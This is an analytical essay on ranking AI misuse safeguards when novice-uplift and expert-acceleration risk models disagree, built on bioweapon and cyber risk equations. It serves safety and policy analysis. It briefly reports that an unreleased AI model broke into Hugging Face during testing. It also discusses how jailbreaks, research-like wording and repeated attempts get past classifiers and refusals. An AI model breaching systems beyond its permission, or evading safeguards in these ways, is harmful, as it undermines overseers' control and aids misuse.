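# Ranking AI safeguards when causal models of misuse disagree

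## The decision, and why the choice of risk model can change it

Safeguards against AI misuse are measures that developers, governments and suppliers take to keep people from using AI systems to cause serious harm. Most of the misuse provisions in large AI developers' safety policies cover extreme cases, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Some safeguards are built into the AI product, others control who may use it, and a few operate outside the AI industry, for example at companies that make DNA to order.

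All of these safeguards have drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI estimated that new monitoring for its most capable AI models would take roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for a new AI model, warns that extra checks can slow or stop honest work, including work on cyber defence. There tends to be money and staff for only one more safeguard, so a developer, or a regulator deciding what to require of developers, has to judge which one would prevent the most harm for its cost.

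In an invented example, a developer whose AI model is good at biology can fund one of three safeguards that cost the same. Query blocking uses classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that stop the main one from answering dangerous requests. Vetted access means checking who users are before giving them advanced biological capabilities. Synthesis screening means checking DNA orders and customers before the supplier ships any material.

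Catastrophic attacks are too rare for anyone to count how many each safeguard has stopped, so the developer has to reason about how an attack would happen and at which steps each safeguard would hinder it.

### Risk models and uplift

A risk model is a causal chain from an AI capability to harm, with a probability or a quantity at each step. A very simple one has three steps: how many people make a serious attempt in a year, how much AI adds to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and how many people a successful attack kills. With invented numbers, suppose that 10 people a year try, that AI adds 0.4 percentage points to each one's chance of success, and that a success kills 5,000. Multiplying along the chain gives

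10 × 0.004 × 5,000 = 200 expected deaths a year from AI.

The figure is an average over many years. The chain implies one additional successful attack every 25 years, with nothing in between.

A safeguard is valuable because it reduces one of these numbers. Query blocking reduces the middle one, and better vaccines would reduce the last. If query blocking removes 60% of what AI adds, it prevents 120 expected deaths a year in the invented case. If vetted access removes 20%, it prevents 40, so query blocking is the better choice if the two cost the same.

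The middle step depends on what researchers call uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than the same person would with other tools, usually the internet. An AI model that recites textbook material may look alarming in a demonstration but provide little uplift, because the person could have read the textbook. Uplift also depends on the person as much as on the AI model. A virologist may gain nothing from an explanation that a beginner needs, but may save a month with a subtle suggestion that the beginner might not be able to use.

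### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the chain

A calculation like this is uncertain in two ways. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a risk model whose structure the analyst takes as given, such as whether AI adds 0.1 or 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which causal steps and links the model should contain. Analysts can often reduce parameter uncertainty by running a larger trial, but structural uncertainty may remain however many trials they run if all of them measure steps in the same chain.

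In the invented case, suppose the developer initially knows only that AI adds between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. Query blocking might then prevent 30 to 210 expected deaths a year, and vetted access 10 to 70. The developer pays for a big trial with untrained volunteers, which narrows the range to between 0.35 and 0.45 points. Query blocking now prevents between 105 and 135 expected deaths a year, and vetted access between 35 and 45. These estimates are much more precise, but the trial could not have changed the ranking, because the number it measured multiplies both benefits equally and query blocking is three times as valuable whatever that number is.

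Now suppose that the chain was wrong, and that the harm AI adds comes from trained teams. Two such teams try each year, AI adds 2 percentage points to each one's chance of success, and a success again kills 5,000 people. AI still adds 200 expected deaths a year (2 × 0.02 × 5,000). But query blocking prevents only 10% of them, or 20 a year, because the teams' questions look like ordinary research, while vetted access prevents half, or 100 a year. A developer who trusted the trial would choose query blocking, the wrong safeguard, and would do so with more confidence than before, since the trial did not measure how many trained teams there are or how they would get past a classifier.

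Better estimates are still worth having because they can change a ranking when the causal chain is right. Estimates of the share of harm each safeguard removes matter most, since safeguards differ in that share. But better estimates cannot correct a chain that leaves out the people who would do the damage.

### Novice uplift and expert acceleration

In the novice-uplift model, AI adds harm mainly by letting people with little training do what they could not do before. There are many such people, and nearly all have been held back by not knowing how to do the work or how to recover when it goes wrong. An AI model can teach them, but they have to ask it questions, often many of them and often in plain words, because they do not know enough to disguise what they are after. This gives classifiers a lot to detect, which is why query blocking tends to rank first in this risk model. Vetted access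 adds less, since few novices would qualify for advanced biological tools. The main weakness of query blocking is that one skilled person can find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets them past the safeguards, and share it with many unskilled people.

In the expert-acceleration model, AI adds harm mainly by making trained people or teams faster, more successful or able to do something worse. There are far fewer of them than untrained people, and each starts much closer to success. They want help with design, analysis and troubleshooting rather than the basics, and their requests can be nearly indistinguishable from those of a vaccine laboratory. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop the laboratory. Vetted access therefore tends to rank highest, because it checks who is asking, though a trained person who intends harm may pass the check if they hold a real post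 at a real institute.

The value of synthesis screening depends less on which account of misuse is right, because screening applies to anyone who has to buy DNA, regardless of their training or which company's AI model they used.

Both accounts are probably partly true, since some novices and some experts will gain something from AI. The developer needs to know where most of the added harm comes from, because that determines where one more safeguard does the most good.

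### The distinction in company safety frameworks

AI companies already draw a line of this kind. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe what an AI model must be able to do before the company calls for stronger safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected its AI models to be capable of "novice uplift" soon, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, treated the creation of wholly new biological threats as a stage not yet reached.

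The three most important documents here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's framework reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026), which described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite of the framework, as Constantin reported, after one of its unreleased AI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, came close to the framework's top threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds on 1 September, when it applied them to Astra. The three documents' thresholds for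 biological and chemical weapons are as follows.

| Company | Help to people with basic training | Help to experts or well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help to anyone with a basic relevant technical background in creating a known threat | "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or an AI model with tools completing the whole production cycle without human intervention |
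| Anthropic | Significant help to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Standing in for scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind | No threshold by training. One level covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at severe scale; a lower level covers significant but not severe harm | No separate threshold |

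OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish novices from experts, but Google DeepMind does not. Its two levels differ in the amount of harm, and it describes the people involved by their resources. A small, poorly funded, highly trained group would therefore fall under the same threshold as a lone beginner.

Even the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds match the two risk models imperfectly, because the weapon changes from known to novel as the user becomes more skilled. A trained team that used AI to make a known weapon in half the time would be a central case of expert acceleration, but it would fit none of either company's descriptions. A developer that relied on these thresholds alone to understand expert misuse would see only the most extreme part of it.

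The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An AI model no better than the best of 2023 could count as providing uplift against the 2021 baseline but none against the 2023 one.

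A company's assumptions about who would misuse its model affect the safeguards it recommends. At its severe-harm threshold, Google DeepMind recommends a moderate level of security against model theft, level 2+ on a scale adapted from the research organisation RAND, partly because it thinks the actors likely to gain the most uplift are unlikely to be capable thieves. Where the threat is well-resourced teams building novel weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole would probably need security close to RAND's level 4. The two companies are also considering different weapons, so their assumptions about the user do not explain the whole gap, but Google DeepMind's argument would fail if the main beneficiaries were well-funded professionals.

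Anthropic has also changed which skilled users it worries about. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) records that it added a threshold in March 2025 for help to moderately resourced state programmes, and revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". It now has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and lacks only the rare specialist. These revisions changed the structure of a risk model, which adjusting its probabilities could not have done.

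It is also hard to know whether an AI model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI applied its novice threshold as a precaution when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with software tools. It had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. More recent tests assess more expert skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one from November 2026 in which the AI model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, to explore whether an AI model could help researchers decide what to test.

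Cyber misuse is harder to divide by type of attacker. An AI model reaches OpenAI's High cyber threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and one way to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold and names no type of attacker. Once the AI model does most of the work, it may be equally useful to a beginner and a professional. A developer still has to decide which safeguard to spend its next million dollars on, even if it already has more than one in place. For Astra, for example, OpenAI strengthened refusals, so that the AI model turned down 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It also limited the most advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers.

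### Three ways to handle rival risk models

When two risk models rank different safeguards first, the developer has three options. It can present a separate ranking for each risk model. It can assign each risk model a probability of being the right one among those considered (its model weight) and rank the safeguards by their weighted average benefit. Or it can choose a robust safeguard, one that does acceptably well in every risk model, without relying on any particular set of weights.

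## Writing down the rival risk models

The three-step chain in the invented example treats everyone who makes an attempt alike. To find out whether novices or experts account for the harm AI adds, an analyst has to divide people into groups by skill, write out the chain for each group and add up the results:

H = sum over groups of (A × L × O × R × E × D).

H is the expected number of deaths per year. For each group, A is the number of people who could afford an attempt, L is the share of them able to make the weapon, O is the share of those able people who would get past practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, and R is the share who try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack escalates into a catastrophe, and D is the number of deaths if it does. The letters come from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report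 for the research organisation GovAI that estimates every term for one kind of biological attack. The harm AI adds is H with AI minus H without it.

The invented example fits this form. Suppose there are 10 million novices and one in a million tries each year, which makes 10 attempts. Half of the able ones get past the practical obstacles, one attack in five escalates, and each escalation kills 5,000 people. AI raises the share who are able from 1% to 5%:

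without AI, 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 50 expected deaths a year;

with AI, 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 250.

AI therefore adds 200 expected deaths. Suppose there are also 20,000 trained teams, one in 10,000 of them tries each year, and AI raises the share who are able from 20% to 40%. With the other terms unchanged, expected deaths rise from 200 to 400, so AI again adds 200. The trained teams are the more dangerous group with or without AI, yet AI adds the same harm through each group. Ranking groups by danger can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the harm AI adds, and safeguards on AI mostly affect the added harm.

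The two risk models place AI's effect in different terms of the equation.

| Term | Novice-uplift model | Expert-acceleration model |
|---|---|---|
| A, people who could afford an attempt | Little change, unless AI makes the work cheaper | Little change |
| L, share able | The main effect: rises many times over from a very low start | Rises, but from a much higher start |
| O, share who get past practical obstacles | Rises if AI helps with planning | Small change, since trained people often have a plausible reason for their work |
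| R, share who try | May rise as people learn that AI would help them | May rise, because faster teams can make more attempts |
| E, chance of escalation | Little change if novices copy known weapons | May rise if AI helps experts develop something new |
| D, deaths if it escalates | Little change | May rise a great deal |

Each share applies only to the people who passed the earlier steps. Reviewers of Righetti's draft pointed out that someone able to make a virus is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely than the average person to manage the practical side too, so he raised his estimates of O. A similar problem affects R, but may have the opposite effect. If people who want to carry out an attack are less competent than the rest of their group, as much of the research on lone terrorists suggests, then multiplying the group's average ability by its rate of intent overstates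 the risk.

### Righetti's estimates for lone attackers

Righetti covers individuals and groups of up to five who, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He sorts them into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with STEM bachelor's degrees, and everyone else with enough money.

He then imagines an AI system without safeguards that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza is 10 percentage points higher with the system's help. The system also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. His central estimates follow, with an arrow wherever AI changes the number.

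| Term | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O, get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E, attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D, deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

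The number of people who could carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

Righetti's summary table labels the O row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the reverse of what the numbers mean. In his detailed section on O, he calls it a success rate, and only that reading comes near his totals. Multiplying A, L and O as success rates gives about 124,000 capable people before AI and 1.1 million after. Treating O as a failure rate gives 306,000 and 3.1 million.

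The mistake would be hard to spot from the headline risk before AI, which comes out at 0.16% a year on the correct reading and 0.18% on the wrong one. But it would change who is responsible for that risk. PhDs account for about three-quarters of it on the correct reading and only a third on the wrong one. (For people without doctorates, Righetti also gives O as 33% in his summary, 26% in his main tables and 50% in a passage of text. The calculations here use 26%.)

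With the label settled, we can split the risk by group. Multiplying A, L, O and R gives each group's annual chance of completing an attack. Each group's share of the attack risk is also its share of expected deaths, because E and D are the same for every group.

| Group | Chance of a completed attack per year, before AI | With AI | Share of risk before AI | Share of the risk AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
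| Biology PhDs | 0.60% | 1.21% | 74% | 12% |
| STEM graduates | 0.16% | 3.43% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone else | 0.05% | 1.04% | 6% | 20% |

So experts account for most of the risk today, but people without doctorates account for almost nine-tenths of the risk AI adds. This seems to strongly support the novice-uplift model, though the result depends on a few judgements Righetti made without direct data.

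Righetti assumes that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try once they know AI would help them. Without that assumption, AI would add a little over half as much risk. He does not assume the same of people with doctorates, even though AI doubles their chance of success in the laboratory. If they also became twice as likely to try, their share of the added risk would rise from 12% to 30%.

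Severity matters even more. In a second scenario, AI also helps people find a more dangerous virus, which raises E to 30% and D to 10 million for every group. Expected deaths reach about 52,000 a year. If only PhDs were skilled enough to use that extra help, and the higher E and D applied to them alone in the same equation, they would account for about 61% of the deaths AI adds. Changing the assumption about who can use this one capability would therefore turn a novice-uplift model into an expert-acceleration model.

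The scope of the work also favours novices. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. He leaves out state programmes and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin gas, and says his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on total biological risk. His model shows that novice uplift could be large, but it cannot show that it would be larger than expert acceleration, because it omits most of the teams that AI might accelerate.

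### How much confidence the numbers deserve

Righetti's 90% intervals for expected deaths are very wide, at 146 to 35,000 a year before AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it. The top of the first interval is well above the central estimate in the second. But much of the uncertainty is about terms that affect both cases, so this overlap doesn't imply that AI might make no difference. For example, if more people want to cause an epidemic than Righetti thinks, both estimates are too low.

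His central figures for deaths are also medians of simulated results, which is why multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 rather than his figure of 2,000. The mean is better for decisions based on expected harm, and it is higher because a few possible outcomes are enormous. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the published ranges imply means about four times the medians.

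Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, reviewed the estimates in March and April 2025. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6%, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti describes these estimates as similar to his own, which is fair given how wide the intervals are. But the increase is what matters for AI safeguards, and theirs is half of his. Among the six experts alone, the median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, though a difference between medians is a rough measure and six people is a small group. The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably drew their estimates towards his.

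### Why long chains favour skilled attackers

Righetti's split raises the question of why PhDs dominate the risk before AI when there are so few of them. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments using a simpler and more general chain, in which an attacker has to pass a series of independent steps. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero for weak attackers, climbing steeply past a certain level of power and then flattening out. Attackers' power follows a power-law distribution, with very many weak attackers and very few strong ones.

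They found that if an attack happened, it would probably come from a powerful person or organisation, even though there are many more weak attackers. If an attack took fewer steps, weaker attackers could quickly become the more likely source.

A strong attacker's advantage compounds with each step an attack requires, so with enough steps it can outweigh the greater number of weak attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 weak attackers for every strong one, and that a weak attacker passes each step 50% of the time and a strong one 90%. With three steps, the 100 weak attackers produce 12.5 successes on average and the strong one produces 0.73. With ten steps, the weak attackers produce 0.10 and the strong one 0.35.

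An AI system that takes over whole steps, or makes them easy enough for almost anyone, shifts the danger towards novices. One that gives people a modest advantage at each step may leave strong attackers as the main danger. Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an attacker can do, so help with the easier steps would achieve little.

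Biology may not have one such step. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical obstacle blocks every attempt today, and that removing one would not make attempts certain to succeed. They saw the obstacles as imperfect layers of defence, where removing two does much more damage than removing one.

### The dispute over numbers, damage and timing

People who worry most about novices start from how many there are. Righetti's figures imply nearly 1,500 people without a biology doctorate for each person with one. If his pre-AI rates of intent applied to everyone in each group, people without doctorates would make two or three attempts a year, and people with doctorates would make one about every 22 years. Even a small increase in the larger group's success rate could produce many more attacks.

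The reply is that most of those attempts would fail. In Righetti's model, a PhD without AI has about a 13% chance of being able to complete an attack, compared with about 0.25% for a STEM graduate. Experts may also be more likely to try, because they know the option exists and people are more willing to start something they expect to finish. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to intend an attack, and many of the experts and forecasters he surveyed thought the gap was larger.

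Those who focus on novices can reply that AI has less to add for people who are already highly skilled. Righetti cites an earlier exercise in which 12 experts put the chance of success at 55 to 75% for highly skilled individuals and 0 to 5% for novices. Someone who already has a 65% chance can improve by a factor of about one and a half at most. Righetti's own estimate for PhDs is much lower, at 20%, but the limit still matters. If AI enabled every biology PhD in his model to make the virus, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise by about half a percentage point, compared with 0.85 points from the much less complete help he assumes for everyone else.

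That limit applies to the chance of success but not to the damage, so the expert-acceleration model depends heavily on severity. A trained team that can already make a known weapon might use AI to make a worse one. Montague (2023) argues that the most dangerous biological agents would take a research programme large enough for intelligence agencies to detect. If so, mainly organisations with many skilled people could cause the worst outcomes, and a model of lone attackers leaves those outcomes out.

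Yet the organisations best able to build such weapons may be among the least willing to release them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a state that had developed a catastrophic weapon would be unlikely to release it on purpose, and compares the chance to that of deliberate nuclear use. The danger to a state's own population reassures the author only a little, because the Soviet Union worked on genetically engineered smallpox anyway. The author estimates that more than 80% of the risk from state programmes comes from accidental or unauthorised release. Sandberg and Nelson's chain begins with an attacker who already intends harm, so it does not show how much rarer that intent is among powerful actors.

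A separate argument is that experts can benefit from a new AI capability before novices can, because they know what to ask a model and can tell when an answer is wrong. By the time AI can take a novice through an entire project, it may have been helping partly trained people past particular obstacles for years. A developer that waits for evidence of novice uplift would then act too late.

Righetti's work on perseverance gives this argument some support. He estimates that of people who put in at least a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In his survey, the median chance that a STEM graduate could make the virus was 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the successes therefore come from the few who keep going. To raise the whole group's success rate by much, AI would have to meet the demanding standard of getting people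 to the end within three to six months, while experts could benefit without such a speedup.

But an early effect is not necessarily a large one. In the invented example, suppose trained teams start to benefit in the first year and novices in the fourth, and each route adds 200 expected deaths a year once it starts. Over five years, the teams account for 1,000 added deaths and novices for 400. Over 20 years, the totals are 4,000 and 3,400. Timing therefore matters much more for a safeguard that has to work within the next few years than for one meant to last.

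Part of the disagreement comes from where people draw the line between novices and trained people. In Righetti's model, two-thirds of the risk that AI adds comes from STEM graduates, who are neither untrained nor experts. OpenAI and Anthropic both count people with basic technical training as novices, and the 88% figure for people without doctorates includes them too. Counting all STEM graduates as trained would cut novices' share of the added risk to a fifth without changing any of the model's estimates. But that would be too generous to the expert-acceleration model, because many of these graduates studied subjects unrelated to biology. It would be better to put people with some relevant training in a separate group.

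### Cyber attacks need another term

An attacker who fails in biology may lose months of work, but a cyber attacker can often try again the same day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore count attempts separately. Their version of the harm equation is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success,

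with damage in dollars. They built nine risk models for different kinds of attack, each with its own attackers and targets. To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

AI can change all four terms. It can bring in new attackers, let existing ones launch more attacks, make each attack more likely to work, or help attackers reach richer and better defended targets. Bringing in new attackers resembles novice uplift, and reaching richer and better defended targets resembles expert acceleration. The other two changes could happen in either risk model.

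Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems available at the time raised the risk in seven of the nine cases. They found that AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, and that no single term explained most of the increase. They also estimated that systems that could reliably do every task in two tests of hacking ability would raise the risk significantly further. Because AI has improved quickly since 2025, those higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

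These results give reason to doubt that one of the two risk models must fit every kind of cyber attack, but they rest on weak evidence. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the others, the researchers had language models stand in for experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible ones. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

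The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This makes it harder to choose between novice uplift and expert acceleration, which differ most in the number of attackers and the damage. The number of people who want to carry out an attack is a similar problem in biology. Righetti thinks further research is less likely to pin it down than his other terms.

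### When to add harms and when to average them

Rival risk models are claims that cannot both be true, such as that AI adds harm mainly through novices and that it adds harm mainly through experts. The analyst gives each claim a model weight and takes the weighted average of the harm estimated under each. But AI can also help a novice and a trained team in the same year. These are two routes to harm in one world, so the analyst should add the harms together. To tell whether models are rivals, the analyst can ask whether both descriptions could be correct in the same year.

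Mistaking routes that operate together for rivals, or the reverse, can change the estimate by a factor of two. In the invented example, AI adds 400 expected deaths a year if both routes operate in full, but an average of 200 if only one does and each is equally likely. Averaging routes that operate together would leave out half the harm, while adding rivals would count harm that can't all occur.

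The easiest way to avoid this is to make each rival model cover the whole risk, including every group. In the invented example, the novice-uplift model then has AI adding 200 deaths through novices and almost none through trained teams, and the expert-acceleration model has the reverse. A model in which AI adds 200 deaths through each group would be another candidate with its own weight. The example uses only the first two models because they rank different safeguards first.

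*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) recommends a separate risk model for each scenario, meaning each combination of attacker, target and method of attack. These models are not rivals. A ransomware gang and a group attacking a power grid can both be active, so their expected damages add. The sum still doesn't cover the whole risk, because the researchers model only representative scenarios.

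Adding also assumes that the groups do not overlap or affect each other, and both assumptions can fail. A graduate who joins a trained team belongs to both groups but should count once. An expert who finds and publishes a jailbreak makes every novice more capable, so some of the harm done by novices depends on the expert. A safeguard that stopped that expert would prevent harm on both routes. Novices can also affect experts, since a few crude attacks could prompt governments to tighten controls on everyone. An analyst who expects such effects to be strong should put them in the equation, for example by making the novices' L depend on whether an expert has published a jailbreak.

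### The null model

In the third model, the null model, AI adds little harm through anyone. This could be true even if AI is good at biology and makes many people more capable, as long as something other than a lack of ability is stopping them.

One version assumes that few people intend to attack. Suppose, in the invented example, that one novice tries every ten years instead of ten every year, and one trained team every 50 years instead of two every year. AI would then add about 4 expected deaths a year, 2 through each group. Another version keeps the original number of attempts but assumes that attackers can rarely get the materials. If only 0.5% of able attackers got past the practical obstacles instead of half, AI would again add about 4 expected deaths a year. In both versions AI improves attackers' abilities as much as before, making novice attacks five times as likely to succeed,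 but it adds few deaths because attacks are rarely attempted or rarely get past the obstacles.

Some historical evidence supports the intent version. Righetti cites nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, and a database with 13 cases of people pursuing such agents between 1993 and 2024. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and conventional weapons are easier to use. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Similar doubts predate today's AI systems. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) listed as a "myth" the idea that the growth of amateur biology could equip bioterrorists.

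The case for a shortage of materials is weaker. In Righetti's survey, the median expert thought only about 10% of STEM graduates could obtain the genetic material for a particular dangerous virus, even without compulsory screening of orders. But a large cluster of experts gave far higher figures, and some cited unpublished tests of suppliers. The question also covered all STEM graduates, not just those capable of making a virus. Many of Righetti's interviewees thought the practical obstacles were significantly easier to overcome than the laboratory work.

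The main difficulty for the null model is that attempts may be rare because attacks are hard. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the view that bioterrorism has been rare and mostly ineffective because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. In the equation, R would then rise with L. Righetti's simulations suggest how much this could matter. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of intent rises to one in a million. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

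Public records may also miss much of the existing intent to cause harm. About eight public incidents in the United States this century have involved the poison ricin, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. These figures are weak evidence of how many people want an epidemic, because ricin is much easier to make than a virus and does not spread.

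As Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper, the absence of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. It does not show that the risk is negligible, and we can infer even less from it about what would happen if such attacks became easier to carry out.

The null model also differs from Righetti's chain in structure, not only in numbers. Even at the bottom of his 90% ranges, expected deaths rise from 146 a year to about 1,200 when AI passes his two tests. To get an increase close to zero, an analyst has to claim that greater ability does not make people more willing to try, or that nearly all the people AI helps would fail at a later step. A trial that measures only how well volunteers do in a laboratory cannot test either claim.

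## Ranking the safeguards inside each risk model

With the rival risk models written down, the analyst ranks the safeguards in each one separately, as though that risk model were certainly right. For each safeguard, the analyst finds the steps of the chain it acts on, estimates the share of AI-added harm it would remove, multiplies that share by the AI-added harm in the risk model and divides by the cost:

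deaths prevented per unit of cost = share removed × AI-added harm ÷ cost.

The safeguard with the highest result ranks first.

Matching each safeguard to a step shows whom it can affect. Query blocking and vetted access both act mainly on L, the share of people able to make the weapon, and they affect only the part of L that is due to AI. Synthesis screening acts on O, because it makes materials harder to get. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped existing recommendations for US biosecurity policy in general onto the stages of a deliberate attack and of a laboratory accident. It found that only some safeguards apply to both.

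Sometimes a risk model has no step for a safeguard to act on. Li, Ferrari and colleagues (2019) had this problem in *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, when they ranked ways to control Ebola in 37 published epidemic models. They wanted to compare cutting transmission in the community, improving hospital treatment and making funerals safer, but 17 of the models represented neither hospitals nor funerals. They estimated the effects of the missing measures from the average share of transmission that hospitals and funerals accounted for in the most detailed models, rather than scoring those measures at zero. The three-step chain that introduced the invented example similarly has no step for obtaining DNA. Screening could still prevent deaths in the world it describes, so the analyst has to add the step or estimate screening's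 effect from a fuller chain.

The formula counts only the harm that AI adds, so it omits some of the benefit of safeguards that also stop attacks made without AI. In the earlier novice chain, expected deaths rise from 50 a year without AI to 250 with it. If screening halves O, it prevents 125 deaths, of which AI added 100 and 25 would have happened without it. A safeguard on the AI model cannot prevent those 25. A developer might reasonably count only the 100, but a government should count all 125. The running example counts only the deaths that AI adds, so it slightly understates the value of screening.

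*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates baseline harm from added harm in risk models of cyber and biological misuse. It bases its cyber estimates on incident data and tests in simulated networks. For biology, it concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a quantitative threshold. Anyone who ranks biological safeguards today therefore relies heavily on judgement, and should check how much each judgement would have to change to alter the ranking.

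### The running example

From here on, the example uses one fixed set of figures in place of the earlier, smaller ones. The developer still chooses among three safeguards that cost the same. AI adds 10,000 expected deaths a year in the novice-uplift model and 6,000 in the expert-acceleration model. All these figures, including those in the table, are invented.

| Safeguard | Novice-uplift model: share removed | Deaths prevented a year | Rank | Expert-acceleration model: share removed | Deaths prevented a year | Rank |
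|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | 60% | 6,000 | 1 | 10% | 600 | 3 |
| Vetted access | 15% | 1,500 | 3 | 60% | 3,600 | 1 |
| Synthesis screening | 45% | 4,500 | 2 | 50% | 3,000 | 2 |

The two models rank the safeguards in opposite order, with screening second in both. If the developer funds query blocking but the expert-acceleration model is right, it prevents 600 deaths a year when it could have prevented 3,600. If it funds vetted access but the novice-uplift model is right, it prevents 1,500 when it could have prevented 6,000.

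### Why query blocking removes 60% or 10%

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate a share like this from tests. The developer first estimates the risk if it never released its AI assistant, based on how long an attack would take and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then estimates the risk if it released the assistant without safeguards. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the time they need to estimate how much effort the safeguards would add for an attacker and how many attackers would give up as a result.

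In the running example, suppose that a novice needs 100 hours to get past the classifiers and that two in five novices would persist. Query blocking then removes 60% of the added harm. A trained team can word its questions like ordinary research, so it might get past the classifiers in a few hours. If nine in ten teams persist, query blocking removes 10%. The safety case bases its estimates on novices' willingness to spend time, so a developer that followed it exactly would fill in only the novice half of the table.

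There is some evidence that 60% is too high. The research group Scale Labs, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only internet search. The AI group consistently did better, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The models' refusals did not appear to hinder the novices much. But the tasks were done on a computer, and dedicated classifiers can be much stricter than a model's own refusals.

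High refusal rates in testing, like Astra's 91.5%, do not show that refusals would stop an attacker either, because an attacker can ask again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one got through. But an attack needs many answers, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying.

### Why vetted access removes 15% or 60%

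Vetted access removes only 15% of the harm AI adds through novices. Few of them would pass the check, but the ordinary version of the AI model would still give them most of the fairly basic help they need. A trained team gains most from the advanced capabilities, which only vetted users can access.

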